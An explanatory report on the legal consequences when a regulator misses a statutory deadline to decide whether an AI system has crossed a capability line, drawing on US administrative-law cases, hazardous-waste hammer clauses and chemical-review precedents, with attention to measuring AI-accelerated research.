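# What happens when a regulator misses its deadline to decide whether an AI system has crossed a capability line

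## The deadline, the decision and the possible defaults

A capability line is a level of AI ability, fixed in law, at which restrictions or duties begin. The ability might be helping a novice to make a biological weapon, or doing AI research without human researchers. A legislature can write such a line into a statute, but it cannot test the systems that arrive afterward, so it has to appoint an agency or expert panel, called the designated body, to decide which of them have reached the line. The legislature may also set a statutory deadline, a date by which, or a period within which, the body must act. The default outcome is the legal result that follows if the deadline passes without a decision, and it can be anything from a ban to a permit.

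Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on one draft that would give the US government the power to block unsafe models. To use that power, somebody would have to find that a model is unsafe. A threshold that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set itself in its safety policy illustrates how much judgment such a finding takes. The threshold concerns research that AI has accelerated, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Anyone applying that test has to choose a measure of progress and a baseline period,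 and then separate the AI's contribution from other changes since then.

### Why the decision may come late

American federal agencies often miss their deadlines. Mastrodimos (2023) calls agency delay chronic and counts more than 1,400 statutory deadlines that agencies failed to meet. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, a 2018 guide for members of Congress, cites several studies in which agencies missed their deadlines much more often than they met them. Some of the delay comes from consultation and careful reasoning, which are worth keeping. The rest has worse causes, including mismanagement and capture by special interests.

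A decision about a new chemical is probably the closest working analogue to a decision about a new AI system. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has 90 days to judge the risk of a new chemical before its maker may manufacture it. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that EPA typically met this deadline for less than 10 percent of the reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022. EPA said the main reason was a lack of staff. GAO recommended better workforce planning, but that recommendation was still open in February 2026 because EPA's chemicals office had paused its staffing plan after a reorganization.

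An AI body would see far fewer notices than EPA does, but each might take more work. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent this autumn estimating how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, conducted about fifteen staff interviews and had access to internal data. METR published on November 5, 85 days after it started, which would have left a body with a 90-day deadline only five days. METR also had the company's cooperation throughout and did not have to write a legal decision that could survive a lawsuit.

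The US government's evaluators would start from a weak position. The Commerce Department evaluates advanced models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Staff have left, and the center has no permanent leader.

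More staff would not settle what the tests mean. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. By Bot Mutiny's account, METR's estimate for Anthropic was that scores on a composite of benchmarks were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other choices of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. If a statute drew its line at a doubling of the earlier rate, the line would fall inside the interval, and the regulator could defend either answer.

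People with good access to the evidence also sometimes disagree about what it shows. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July 15 models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review 113 days after July 15. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had also crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research. At the time, the company had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

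Missing information is a separate problem, and each side tends to blame the other for it. GAO interviewed 19 chemical manufacturers for *New Chemicals Program* (2025), and 16 had experienced delays, which they attributed to short staffing and reviewers' lack of expertise at EPA, among other things. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, analyzed EPA's data and concluded that industry is the main cause of the delays, with many cases waiting on the company. Both accounts can be true of different cases. With AI, the developer holds nearly all the evidence and may have commercial reasons to keep it private even after an evaluator has seen it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. A regulator in the same position would have to justify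 its decision without publishing the evidence that best supports it.

Politics may also delay a decision. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the center's officials were recently told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry, while others think closeness to the president might bring the center prominence and money. Political pressure could serve the industry just by delaying a finding, which is safer for the people involved than issuing a false one because they would have no finding to defend.

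### Late rules and late cases

A case deadline applies to the decision about one system, product or application, while a rulemaking deadline applies to the general rules or tests the body will use to decide cases. The consequences of missing these two kinds of deadline differ considerably.

A statute might require a license for any system above a capability line and give a designated body twelve months to write the tests that define the line. If the body doesn't write the tests, no system counts as above the line, no developer needs a license, and the deadlines for deciding individual cases never start. The statute is in force but has no effect. Twelve months would also be a tight deadline. The Congressional Research Service reports that the average federal rulemaking takes between one and two years, and that a statutory deadline shortens it by only a few months. If the statute instead forbids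 the release of a system until it passes the tests, the body's failure to write them in effect stops every developer.

A late case decision concerns one system and the people it affects, so it is the smaller failure, at least while it is rare. When a regulator is late nine times in ten, as EPA was, the default outcome applies to most applicants, and the legislature should have chosen it as carefully as the standard for approval.

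Congress has sometimes guarded against late rules by writing the consequence of a missed deadline into the statute. The 1984 hazardous waste law, for instance, banned certain disposal methods outright if EPA's rules for them were late. Lawyers call this a hammer clause, meaning that a stated rule or restriction takes effect automatically when the agency misses its deadline. *Statutory Hammers* (2026) defines hammers as strong statutory default rules. Sylvester (2024) describes them as self-executing deadlines, but prefers ordinary deadlines that courts enforce. A complete ban is a hard hammer, while a partial or conditional restriction, such as a ban only on developers who lack certain safeguards, is a soft hammer.

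### The two parts of a default

In chemicals law, Congress kept the 90-day deadline but changed the default. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, an article from the law firm Wiley, explains that from 1976 to 2016 a company could bring a new chemical to market after a 90-day review if EPA raised no objection. Since the 2016 amendments, EPA must make an affirmative determination on safety before the chemical can go to market (EPA, 2016). If EPA misses the deadline, the U.S. Code's *Toxic Substances Control* (2016) requires the agency to refund the applicant's fees, but EPA must still make the decision, and the chemical stays off the market until it does.

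The period is the same under both versions, and a company on day 45 has to wait under either one. The versions differ only from day 91. A default therefore has two parts, which a drafter has to settle separately. The first is what the developer may do during the period; if it may not proceed, there is a hold. The second is what changes when the period ends.

| Default outcome | While the clock runs | When it runs out with no decision | What the body can do afterward |
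|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic restriction | Hold, or no hold | The hold continues, or a restriction begins | End the restriction by deciding in the developer's favor |
| Automatic clearance | Hold | The hold ends and the developer may proceed | Use its ordinary powers against the system |
| Deemed approval | Hold | The application counts as granted | Suspend or revoke the approval, if it has grounds |
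| Fallback rule | Hold, or no hold | A rule written in advance applies | Replace that rule with its own decision |
| Transfer to another decider | Hold, or no hold | Another official or body may or must decide | Depends on the statute |
| No stated consequence | Hold, or no hold | Nothing new happens; any hold lasts as long as its wording provides | Decide late, perhaps under a court order |

Automatic clearance and deemed approval both let the developer go ahead when the body misses its deadline, but they have different legal effects. Automatic clearance only lifts the bar on proceeding. The developer has no permit and the body has made no finding, so if the body later concludes that the system is dangerous, it can act as it could against any other system on the market. Under deemed approval, which some permitting statutes provide for, the developer holds something with the legal force of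 a permit. The developer can rely on it until the body revokes it, which the body can do only on the grounds and by the procedure the statute allows.

How much a missed deadline matters depends on what powers the regulator still has afterwards, and a power to act later is worth little if the legislature has made it hard to use. The old chemicals law provided for automatic clearance, and *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* points out that it also limited EPA's ability to regulate chemicals already in commerce and to collect data on them.

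Some consequences fall on the agency and do not change the applicant's position. The fee refund is one. The Congressional Research Service mentions another, a statute that withheld part of the budget of certain offices until the agency issued its rule. Such penalties may make officials act sooner, but they do not determine whether a developer may switch the system on, so they can only supplement a default.

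A transfer may also fail to produce a decision. Under US fisheries law, if a regional council is late in preparing a plan for managing a fishery, the Secretary of Commerce "may" prepare one instead. When conservationists sued over unprotected herring and shad, a federal appeals court held that "may" gave the Secretary a choice, not a duty. If the second decision-maker is free to do nothing, the rules also need a default for when that happens.

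Everything so far assumes that both sides know when the clock started. At EPA, the 90 days begin only once the agency has checked a notice and found it complete, as GAO describes. Other statutes allow a deadline to be suspended (lawyers call this tolling) or restarted, for instance because information is missing. This is reasonable, since no one can judge a system from an incomplete file, but a regulator that is running late can also use it to avoid ever missing the deadline.

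### A 90-day case

Suppose that on day 0 a developer notifies the designated body of a system that may be able to automate AI research. The notice is complete, and the body has 90 days to decide. During that time, the developer may not release the system or use it in its own research. By day 90, the body has not responded.

The ban on internal use is the most important part of this hold, because a system that can do AI research will do it first inside the company that built it. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models make their work about twelve times as fast. A hold on release alone would still allow that use, so the default outcome on day 90 would make little difference.

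Under automatic restriction, the system stays idle after the 90-day deadline passes, and the developer doesn't know for how long. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimated, 90 days bring about as much progress as 171 days once did, so the system may be out of date by the time the regulator decides. The public is protected from a system that nobody has cleared, but goes without any good it would have done. The restriction may also tilt the market toward older products. Six of the 19 chemical manufacturers told GAO that EPA's reviews had this effect.

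Under automatic clearance, the developer can put the system to work on day 91, knowing that the body may still order it to stop. The public has no finding to rely on and has to hope that a later order would come in time, because an order cannot reverse some things. If the system has spent two months helping to design its successor, the successor will still exist after the system is stopped.

Deemed approval gives the developer more security than clearance does, and the developer can show this to investors and customers. It is worse for the public in one respect, because a system the regulator never judged has the same legal standing as one that passed.

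A fallback rule might let the developer use the system in research from day 91, but only with outside monitoring and a cap on how many copies run at once. Because the rule is in the statute, the developer can plan for it from the start. Whether the rule protects the public depends on how well the legislature guessed, possibly years earlier, which safeguards such a system would need.

If the case passes to another decider, such as the Secretary of Commerce, the effect on the developer depends on whether the hold continues during the second review. The public gets another chance at a real decision, but the new decider may know less about the technology and be more subject to political influence.

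Last, the statute may provide only that the body "shall decide within 90 days." The effect of a missed deadline then depends on the wording of the hold. A developer that must wait "until the body decides" remains restricted, while one that must wait "for 90 days" can go ahead. If the wording is unclear, the developer has to either leave the system idle or risk breaking the law, and members of the public who fear the system cannot tell whether it is still on hold. Either side may go to court, where a judge may order the body to decide but cannot dictate the decision.

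## Deadlines with no stated consequence

Congress rarely includes a hammer clause. It usually provides that an agency "shall" act by a certain date, without stating a consequence for missing it. Under such a law, a designated body that had not decided about an AI system by day 90 would have broken the law but would almost certainly keep its power to decide. The developer's position would stay the same in the meantime, unless the legislature had written the hold to expire.

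### A late agency can still act

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986). Pierce County, in Washington State, had received two federal grants for job training, and the law required the Secretary of Labor to decide any allegation of misuse within 120 days. Government auditors filed reports on the grants in September and December 1978. The Labor Department did not decide until 1981 that the county had spent some of the money on ineligible people. An administrative law judge put the repayments at $108,000 and $265,000. The county argued that the Secretary could not recover any money because he had missed the deadline, and a federal appeals court agreed.

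The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the word "shall" alone does not remove an agency's power to act after a deadline. The justices doubted that Congress had meant a late decision to be void, because resolving a whole dispute in 120 days depends partly on things the Secretary cannot control. Voiding late decisions would also have made taxpayers pay for the officials' delay. A person harmed by the delay could instead have sued to make the Secretary decide, which was a less drastic remedy.

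*Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) also gives a practical reason for letting agencies act after a deadline. Legislators set deadlines to push agencies into tasks they may not want, and an agency that lost its power by being late would escape the task. If that rule applied to a capability line, officials who wanted to spare a developer could do so by missing the deadline.

Later courts have followed *Brock*. In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that since *Brock* it had never read a statute saying only that an agency "shall" act by a certain date as ending the agency's power to act after that date. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (2010) applied the rule to the Labor Department, which had 30 days to decide whether a complaint against an employer had a reasonable basis. The department acted eighteen months late, and Judge Rendell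 concluded that it could still impose sanctions.

The rule may have exceptions. Sylvester, in *Compelling Compliance*, reads the cases as requiring a clear statement from Congress before an agency loses its power. But in a footnote in *Brock*, the justices declined to hold that a statute must expressly say so for its deadline to bar late action. A developer could still argue that a particular AI law implied a cutoff, though it would probably lose.

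In all these cases an agency acted against somebody after its deadline had passed. The cases support the view that a regulator could still restrict an AI system on day 200, even if the wording of the hold had let the developer start using it on day 91.

### Suing for a decision

Someone waiting for a decision can ask a federal court to order one, usually under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them. Section 706(1) requires courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed."

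The plaintiff first has to show that the delay has harmed them, which lawyers call standing. A developer with a finished system sitting idle is losing money, and courts readily accept that as harm. People who fear a system already in use have a harder time, because the Supreme Court does not hear "generalized grievances", or complaints that the government is failing to follow the law. Sylvester thinks the right plaintiff, such as a state that can point to a cost of its own, can sometimes get around this. Congress can't in practice sue over its own deadlines, according to Atherley's *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (2015). The threat of a lawsuit therefore works best against delays that cost a company money. If the law lets a system run while the regulator considers it, there may be nobody who both wants a decision and has standing to demand one.

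The plaintiff must then identify a discrete action that the law requires. This requirement comes from *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), in which environmentalists complained that the Bureau of Land Management had let off-road vehicles damage land it was supposed to preserve. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because a court cannot give an agency a general order to do its job better. Justice Scalia gave the failure to "take some decision by a statutory deadline" as an example of what a court can compel. A duty to decide about a named system within 90 days would easily meet the requirement, while a duty to monitor advanced AI probably would not.

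A law that tells an agency to review something may not require it to finish the review. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department began to review its environmental procedures for offshore drilling, and more than six years later it had not finished. The statute said that agencies "shall continue to review" their procedures. According to the Congressional Research Service, a court held that this required the department to review its procedures but not to complete a review. A legislature that told a body to "review" an AI system within 90 days, without adding "and decide," could run into the same problem.

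If the plaintiff wins, the court can order the agency to act and can set a date, but it normally can't tell the agency what to decide. Sylvester traces this limit back to cases older than the 1946 act. In one from 1943, the grocery chain Safeway complained that federal price controllers had not answered its petitions in time, and the court ordered the administrator to use his judgment without telling him how. The exception is a duty that involves no judgment, which courts have long been willing to enforce as written. If a statute drew its capability line at a fixed score on a named test, a court might be able to order the agency to record the result. Under any vaguer standard, a developer that wins its lawsuit may only get a prompt refusal.

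### Whether the court has to issue an order

Federal appeals courts disagree about what should happen once a plaintiff proves that an agency missed its deadline. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), the Tenth Circuit held that courts must order the agency to act, whatever its reason for the delay. The Secretary of the Interior was late in designating critical habitat for the Rio Grande silvery minnow, an endangered fish, and blamed a backlog that built up when Congress froze spending for 13 months. Section 706(1) provides that courts "shall" compel action unlawfully withheld, and the court held that an agency unlawfully withholds action when it misses a date set by Congress. The Fourth and Ninth Circuits agree.

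The D.C. Circuit weighs the delay instead. It uses six considerations, known as the TRAC factors after a 1984 case about telephone charges:

- The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason."
- A timetable set by Congress can show what is reasonable.
- Delay is less tolerable when health and welfare are at stake than when the interests are economic.
- The court considers what more important work an order would displace.
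- It also considers whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
- It doesn't need to find bad faith.

A missed statutory deadline counts against the agency in court, but a judge may still decline to order it to act. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the Food and Drug Administration admitted that it had repeatedly broken its 180-day deadline for generic drug applications. The court still refused to order faster decisions for Barr, because the agency was behind with all applicants and an order would only have moved Barr ahead of the others.

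Sylvester objects that the D.C. Circuit's approach treats action "unlawfully withheld" and action "unreasonably delayed" as the same thing, and lets judges overrule a choice Congress has already made. Defenders of the approach can point to another section of the same act, which preserves a court's power to deny relief on equitable grounds. The court's view matters more than most courts' because many statutes send challenges there, sometimes exclusively.

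For an AI developer, the outcome under the D.C. Circuit's test would depend a good deal on how many systems were awaiting a decision. If the regulator had only one system before it, the reasoning in *Barr* would have little force. If it had thirty and was late with all of them, the developer might well lose, especially since the test gives less weight to interests such as lost revenue.

Some trial judges have taken a middle position. Judge Young (1991), in *Conservation Law Foundation of New England, Inc. v. Reilly*, required EPA to prove either that meeting the deadline was impossible or that it had tried with "utmost diligence." EPA had missed deadlines in 1988 and 1989 for assessing hazardous waste sites at federal facilities. It failed to prove either point, partly because one of its regional offices had finished its assessments on time. Although EPA lost, Young gave it the full periods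 in the original statute again, 18 months for the first task and 30 for the second, which put the new final deadline more than four years after the old one.

### How often agencies are late

The best-known early count is a 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute. Lazarus (1991), in *The Tragedy of Distrust in the Implementation of Federal Environmental Law*, reports that the study found only about 14 percent of the deadlines in federal environmental statutes had been met. Most of the deadlines applied to EPA, and a third allowed six months or less. Lazarus writes that Congress kept giving EPA impossible tasks and too little money, but he does not blame any one institution for the missed deadlines.

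Atherley made a broader count from the federal government's published regulatory agenda. Other figures come from GAO, Wu and *EPA's Missed Deadlines Causing Widespread Dysfunction* (2016) by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group critical of regulation.

| Deadlines | Share missed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Federal environmental statutes, as of 1985 | About 86% | Lazarus |
| 62 deadlines in the Superfund amendments, due by September 1988 | 56% | GAO |
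| 338 actions under the Clean Air Act amendments, as of 2005 | 76% | Wu, citing GAO |
| More than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines, as of 2016 | 84% | Competitive Enterprise Institute |
| 2,684 deadlines across federal agencies, 1995–2014 | 53% | Atherley |
| Just under 600 deadlines set by courts, 1995–2014 | About 20% | Atherley |

Atherley found that EPA met 64.5 percent of its deadlines, the best record among the ten agencies with the most deadlines, but its rate was far lower in the two Clean Air Act counts. Atherley relied on due dates that agencies reported and counted interim rules as finished ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute included EPA's reviews of state pollution plans. It's safer to conclude that agencies miss at least half of their statutory deadlines than to rely on any one percentage.

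Agencies also tend to miss deadlines by a long way. Wu cites a 2008 calculation by Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell that agencies finished an average of 386 days late, and 508 days late for significant actions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute found that overdue Clean Air Act duties were late by an average of 4.3 years. Agencies are late partly because Congress asks for too much at once. According to Wu, the Dodd-Frank financial reforms called for more than 400 rules within a year, and by May 2023 agencies had written only 224.

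Most of these deadlines were for general rules, so they are only a rough guide to how a regulator would handle individual AI systems. EPA finished fewer than one in ten of its new chemical reviews on time, which suggests that decisions on individual cases can be late even more often.

The low figure for court-set deadlines partly supports enforcement by lawsuit, but a court usually sets its date after the agency has missed one, and often takes the agency's own estimate of how long it needs. Atherley's example is a workplace safety rule on hexavalent chromium, an industrial chemical. A union and an advocacy group petitioned for the rule in 1993, lost a lawsuit over the delay, won a second one in 2002 and then settled on a timetable. The agency met both dates in the settlement and issued the rule in 2006, thirteen years after the petition.

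### Two lawsuits over hazardous waste

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 gave EPA eighteen months, until April 1978, to write rules for hazardous waste. EPA missed the deadline. A lawsuit began that autumn, and the State of Illinois, environmental groups and a waste industry association were eventually on the same side.

Judge Gesell recounts in *State of Ill. v. Gorsuch* (1981) that the court told EPA in January 1979 to issue the rules by December. In December it moved the date to the fall of 1980. After that date passed too, the court asked in April 1981 for a progress report by September, and in September it gave EPA another month to write it. In the report, EPA asked for two more years. Its new administrator explained that the research done mostly under her predecessor was not an adequate basis for the rules on land disposal.

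Gesell refused. He ordered EPA to issue the rules for existing land disposal sites by February 1, 1982, 46 months after Congress's deadline, and ruled out any further extension. He reasoned that by allowing only eighteen months, Congress had shown that it did not expect EPA to solve every problem first. The agency could issue rules based on what it knew and revise them later. The same reasoning would apply to AI. But a judge who can't write the rules can do little except set another date. The court had taken three years to reach this point, and during that time the disposal sites operated without the standards Congress had ordered.

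Congress responded in 1984 with amendments that added at least 44 new deadlines, some of them with hammer clauses. One deadline without a hammer clause required EPA to issue standards for certain underground waste tanks by March 1, 1985. EPA missed it, and in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986), Judge Flannery found that much of the delay this time came from the White House. Under an order from President Reagan, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviewed agencies' rules before publication. EPA expected OMB to review its proposed standards in ten days. OMB started on March 4, extended the review on March 25, and asked for significant changes in April. EPA wanted to contain all leaks, while OMB wanted to prevent only those that a risk analysis showed to threaten health. OMB cleared the proposal on June 12, two weeks after the Environmental Defense Fund had sued.

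EPA had sent OMB 169 rules with deadlines, and OMB had extended its review 86 times, with an average delay of 91 days per rule. The president's order exempted rules from review when review would conflict with a statutory deadline, but Flannery concluded that officials ignored the exemption. He declared that OMB had no authority to delay rules under the 1984 amendments past their deadlines. He did not forbid OMB to review them, and he accepted EPA's proposed date for the final standards, June 30, 1986, which was 16 months late.

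An average delay of 91 days would use up all of a 90-day AI review. Reagan's order covered rules, not decisions about individual products, so a finding about one AI system might go to the White House only informally. That could make the delay harder to prove, since the plaintiffs in this case relied on internal documents and EPA's records of how long OMB had taken.

### Whether lawsuits are enough

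Sylvester knows that courts have enforced deadlines unevenly, but she still prefers relying on courts to using hammer clauses, provided that courts follow *Forest Guardians*. She grants that a hammer saves the cost and delay of a lawsuit. But Congress delegates technical questions because it lacks the expertise to answer them, so she worries that a default rule it writes itself may be a bad one, and that the public could be stuck with it when the agency is late through no fault of its own. An agency rushing to avoid the hammer may also write a poor rule, and legislators may never agree on the details of a default.

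This argument is reasonable for general rules, because legislators would probably write bad tests for dangerous AI abilities, and tests that arrive a year late can still govern later systems. But a delay like the one in Illinois's case would leave several generations of AI systems without any tests.

The argument is much weaker for decisions about single systems. In the tank case, the plaintiffs sued on May 30, 1985, and Flannery ruled 243 days later. Both sides agreed that EPA had missed its deadline, and their proposed new dates were only about two months apart, although they also disagreed about OMB's role. Suppose a developer facing a 90-day review, like the one in Senate bill 5616, sued on day 91 and waited as long for a ruling. It would get its order on day 334, and the order would only set a new deadline. By then the developer would probably have a newer system that it cared about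 more, and if the old one had been in use all along, any harm might already have happened. A judge might move faster for one urgent case, and the threat of a suit might hurry the agency, but neither is certain.

Court orders also don't give an agency more staff. Sylvester herself mentions a case in which plaintiffs wanted nine overdue EPA rules when the agency was already working on more than 30 others that the same court had ordered a year earlier.

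Her main objection to hammers is also somewhat weaker here, because a default for a single case doesn't need any technical content. The legislature only has to choose whether the hold continues or ends, and it can let the body replace that result with a real decision at any time. Lawsuits would still be useful alongside such a default. If the hold continues until the body decides, officials who would rather not decide have little reason to hurry, and the developer may need a court to force a decision.

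## Automatic restrictions and fallback rules

In 1984 Congress stopped relying on lawsuits to enforce its most important hazardous waste deadlines. It listed the wastes, set deadlines for EPA to decide how companies could dispose of each group, and specified what companies would lose if EPA was late. In 1990 it tried two other designs, one for food labels and one for air pollution, in which a substitute applied if the agency's rule was late.

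### Why Congress distrusted EPA

Rosbe and Gulley (1984), in *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, report that EPA's first hazardous waste rules were due in 1978 but appeared in 1980, and that the package was not essentially complete until mid-1982. At hearings on bills to renew the program, many members of Congress complained that EPA was unable or unwilling to write all the necessary rules and that the existing rules had loopholes.

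One loophole exempted anyone who produced less than 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month, because EPA lacked the staff to regulate everybody. EPA had promised to regulate smaller producers within two to five years, but Congress lost patience. EPA estimated that the exemption let only 1 percent of hazardous waste escape regulation, while Congress's Office of Technology Assessment thought the amount might equal 10 percent of all the waste already regulated.

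In *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, Mugdan and Adler, two EPA lawyers writing in a private capacity, conclude that between 1980 and 1983 Congress came to see EPA as unwilling or unable to protect the environment, and so chose to act as its own regulatory agency. Much of the new law read like agency regulations, and many provisions took effect without EPA having to write anything.

In *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, Congress declared that land disposal should be the "least favored method" of managing hazardous waste, so it could accept a ban even if EPA never acted. Congress would not find a ban acceptable for some other subjects on which it sets deadlines.

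### The land disposal timetable

Land disposal includes landfills, ponds, waste piles, injection wells and underground mines. Congress set a date for each group of wastes, after which a company could dispose of untreated waste on land only if EPA found, to a reasonable degree of certainty, that nothing hazardous would leave the site for as long as the waste stayed hazardous. Rosbe and Gulley thought this test nearly impossible to meet. The practical alternative was to treat the waste first, for instance by burning it, until it met EPA's standard, but a company could do this only if EPA had set one.

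The dates ran from November 8, 1984:

- After 24 months, the ban covered certain solvents and wastes containing dioxins.
- After 32 months, it covered the "California list," named after earlier state rules. This included liquids with at least 500 milligrams of lead or 20 of mercury per liter, and acids with a pH of 2 or below.
- After 45, 55 and 66 months, EPA had to have dealt with one third, two thirds and finally all of the other wastes on its hazardous list. It had to rank them by hazard and volume and start with the worst.

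The ban for the solvents, dioxins and California list was already in the statute and took effect on its scheduled date unless EPA found it unnecessary. For the remaining wastes, Congress made the consequences of delay more severe over time.

If EPA had no rule for a waste in the first third by month 45, or in the second third by month 55, a restriction known as the soft hammer took effect. A company could still put the waste in a landfill or pond, but only if the site met the technical requirements for new facilities, which normally meant two liners, a system to collect liquid seeping through the waste, and groundwater monitoring. The producer also had to certify to EPA that it had looked for treatment capacity and that the landfill or pond was the only practical alternative. The hard hammer took effect at month 66 and banned every form of land disposal for any listed waste that still had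 no rule.

Congress anticipated that companies would try to wait out a ban by keeping waste in drums and tanks, so it prohibited storing banned waste except to build up the quantity needed for proper treatment or disposal. But where the country lacked treatment capacity for a waste, EPA could postpone the ban by up to two years. A company that had signed a contract for new capacity could get one more year, renewable once.

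The amendments contained other hammers. Companies could no longer inject solvents, dioxins and California list wastes into deep wells if EPA hadn't decided by month 45 whether to allow it. Congress also wrote a fallback rule for small producers of hazardous waste. Unless EPA issued standards by March 31, 1986, businesses producing 100 to 1,000 kilograms a month would have to use shipping papers, send their waste to regulated facilities, report missing shipments and keep records for three years. Rosbe and Gulley expected the change to bring more than 130,000 businesses, such as dry cleaners and gas stations, under the rules. EPA issued its own standards on March 24, a week before the fallback would have applied.

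### What EPA did

Rosbe and Gulley doubted that EPA could meet the land disposal deadlines, even with prodding from industry. The agency met all five, although in 1988 and 1989 only for some of the wastes due.

| Wastes | Deadline | Consequence of having no rule | What EPA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 8, 1986 | Ban, with injection wells on a separate timetable | Issued treatment standards one day early |
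| California list | July 8, 1987 | Ban, with injection wells on a separate timetable | Issued standards for some wastes that day and left the statutory ban on others |
| First third | August 8, 1988 | Soft hammer | Issued standards for some wastes; the soft hammer fell on the rest |
| Second third | June 8, 1989 | Soft hammer | Issued standards for some wastes; the soft hammer fell on the rest |
| Third third | May 8, 1990 | Complete ban | Issued standards for the last third and for the wastes under the soft hammer |

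EPA (1990) announced the last of its five scheduled rules on the day the hard hammer was due to take effect, and declared the program complete. The agency met all five deadlines, though it had met only about one in seven of its environmental deadlines before 1985.

The amendments also set deadlines for the same kind of decision, under the same program, with no automatic ban if EPA missed them, which provides something close to a control group. When EPA added a new waste to its hazardous list after November 1984, it had six months to decide whether to ban that waste from land disposal. EPA fell behind, and the Environmental Defense Fund sued. EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Newly Listed Wastes and Hazardous Debris* (1992) set standards for some of these wastes in August 1992, under a proposed consent decree that had called for them by June.

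The comparison suggests that the hammers made a large difference, but part of that difference may have come from shifting work away from the newly listed wastes. An agency with limited staff will work first on the rules whose absence would stop an industry from disposing of its waste in the usual way. EPA's total output may therefore have risen by less than its record on the five scheduled rules implies.

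### Where the soft hammer fell

For the first third of the wastes, EPA proposed standards for 24 listed wastes in April 1988 and for 17 more in May. EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for First Third Scheduled Wastes* (1988) set no standards for the discarded commercial chemicals in that third, so companies could send most of them to a landfill or pond only under the soft hammer's conditions. EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Second Third Scheduled Wastes* (1989) set standards for some of the wastes left over from the first third and applied the soft hammer to a new group.

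The restriction applied only to landfills and ponds, so a company could still send untreated waste down an injection well until EPA set a standard or the hard hammer took effect. EPA could also put off its own deadlines to some extent by rescheduling wastes. By the time of EPA's (1990) final rule, the agency had moved several petroleum refining wastes and the mixtures of radioactive and hazardous waste into the last third.

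The soft hammer also depended heavily on EPA, the agency whose delay had triggered it. Congress had required "such facility" to meet the standards for new facilities, but did not make clear whether that meant a whole site or only the particular landfill or pond that received the waste. EPA decided it meant the particular landfill or pond, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that reading in February 1989. EPA also had to decide what counted as a practical alternative. By 1989 it expected a producer to contract for whichever practically available treatment did the most environmental good, and to landfill untreated waste only if no treatment was practically available. A drafter who wants a conditional default to work without the late agency has to define the conditions in the statute.

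### The quality of the rushed rules

EPA met its deadlines partly by basing its limits on what treatment could achieve, which was much easier than determining what concentration of each hazardous substance would be safe in the ground. For each type of waste, it identified the best demonstrated treatment technology, measured how much of each substance remained after treatment, and used those concentrations as the legal limits. Companies could meet the limits by other methods.

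EPA also simplified the work of choosing technologies for the first third by dropping a check from its earlier rules on whether a treatment might carry more risk than burying the waste untreated. For three wastes that it believed nobody produced any longer, it proposed only a ban on land disposal, with no treatment. The final rule took effect 83 days after the second set of proposals, which left little time to consider comments on 17 wastes.

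Industry and environmental groups both sued over the rules. Waste treatment companies and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the solvents and dioxins rule in the D.C. Circuit's *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1989). The court accepted that EPA could base its limits on technology, but sent the rule back because the agency hadn't adequately explained why it chose that approach over one based on risk. Oil, steel, chemical and metal-finishing associations challenged the first-third rule. Industry and environmental groups then both challenged the last rule in *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*. In 1992 the court upheld much of that rule but struck down some standards that addressed a property such as corrosiveness but not the toxic substances in the waste.

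It's hard to blame these defeats on the deadlines, because EPA's major rules usually end up in court however long the agency takes to write them. The main structure survived, and EPA could correct the errors later. But the court found EPA's explanation inadequate in 1989, and an agency in a hurry is likely to skimp on explaining its decisions.

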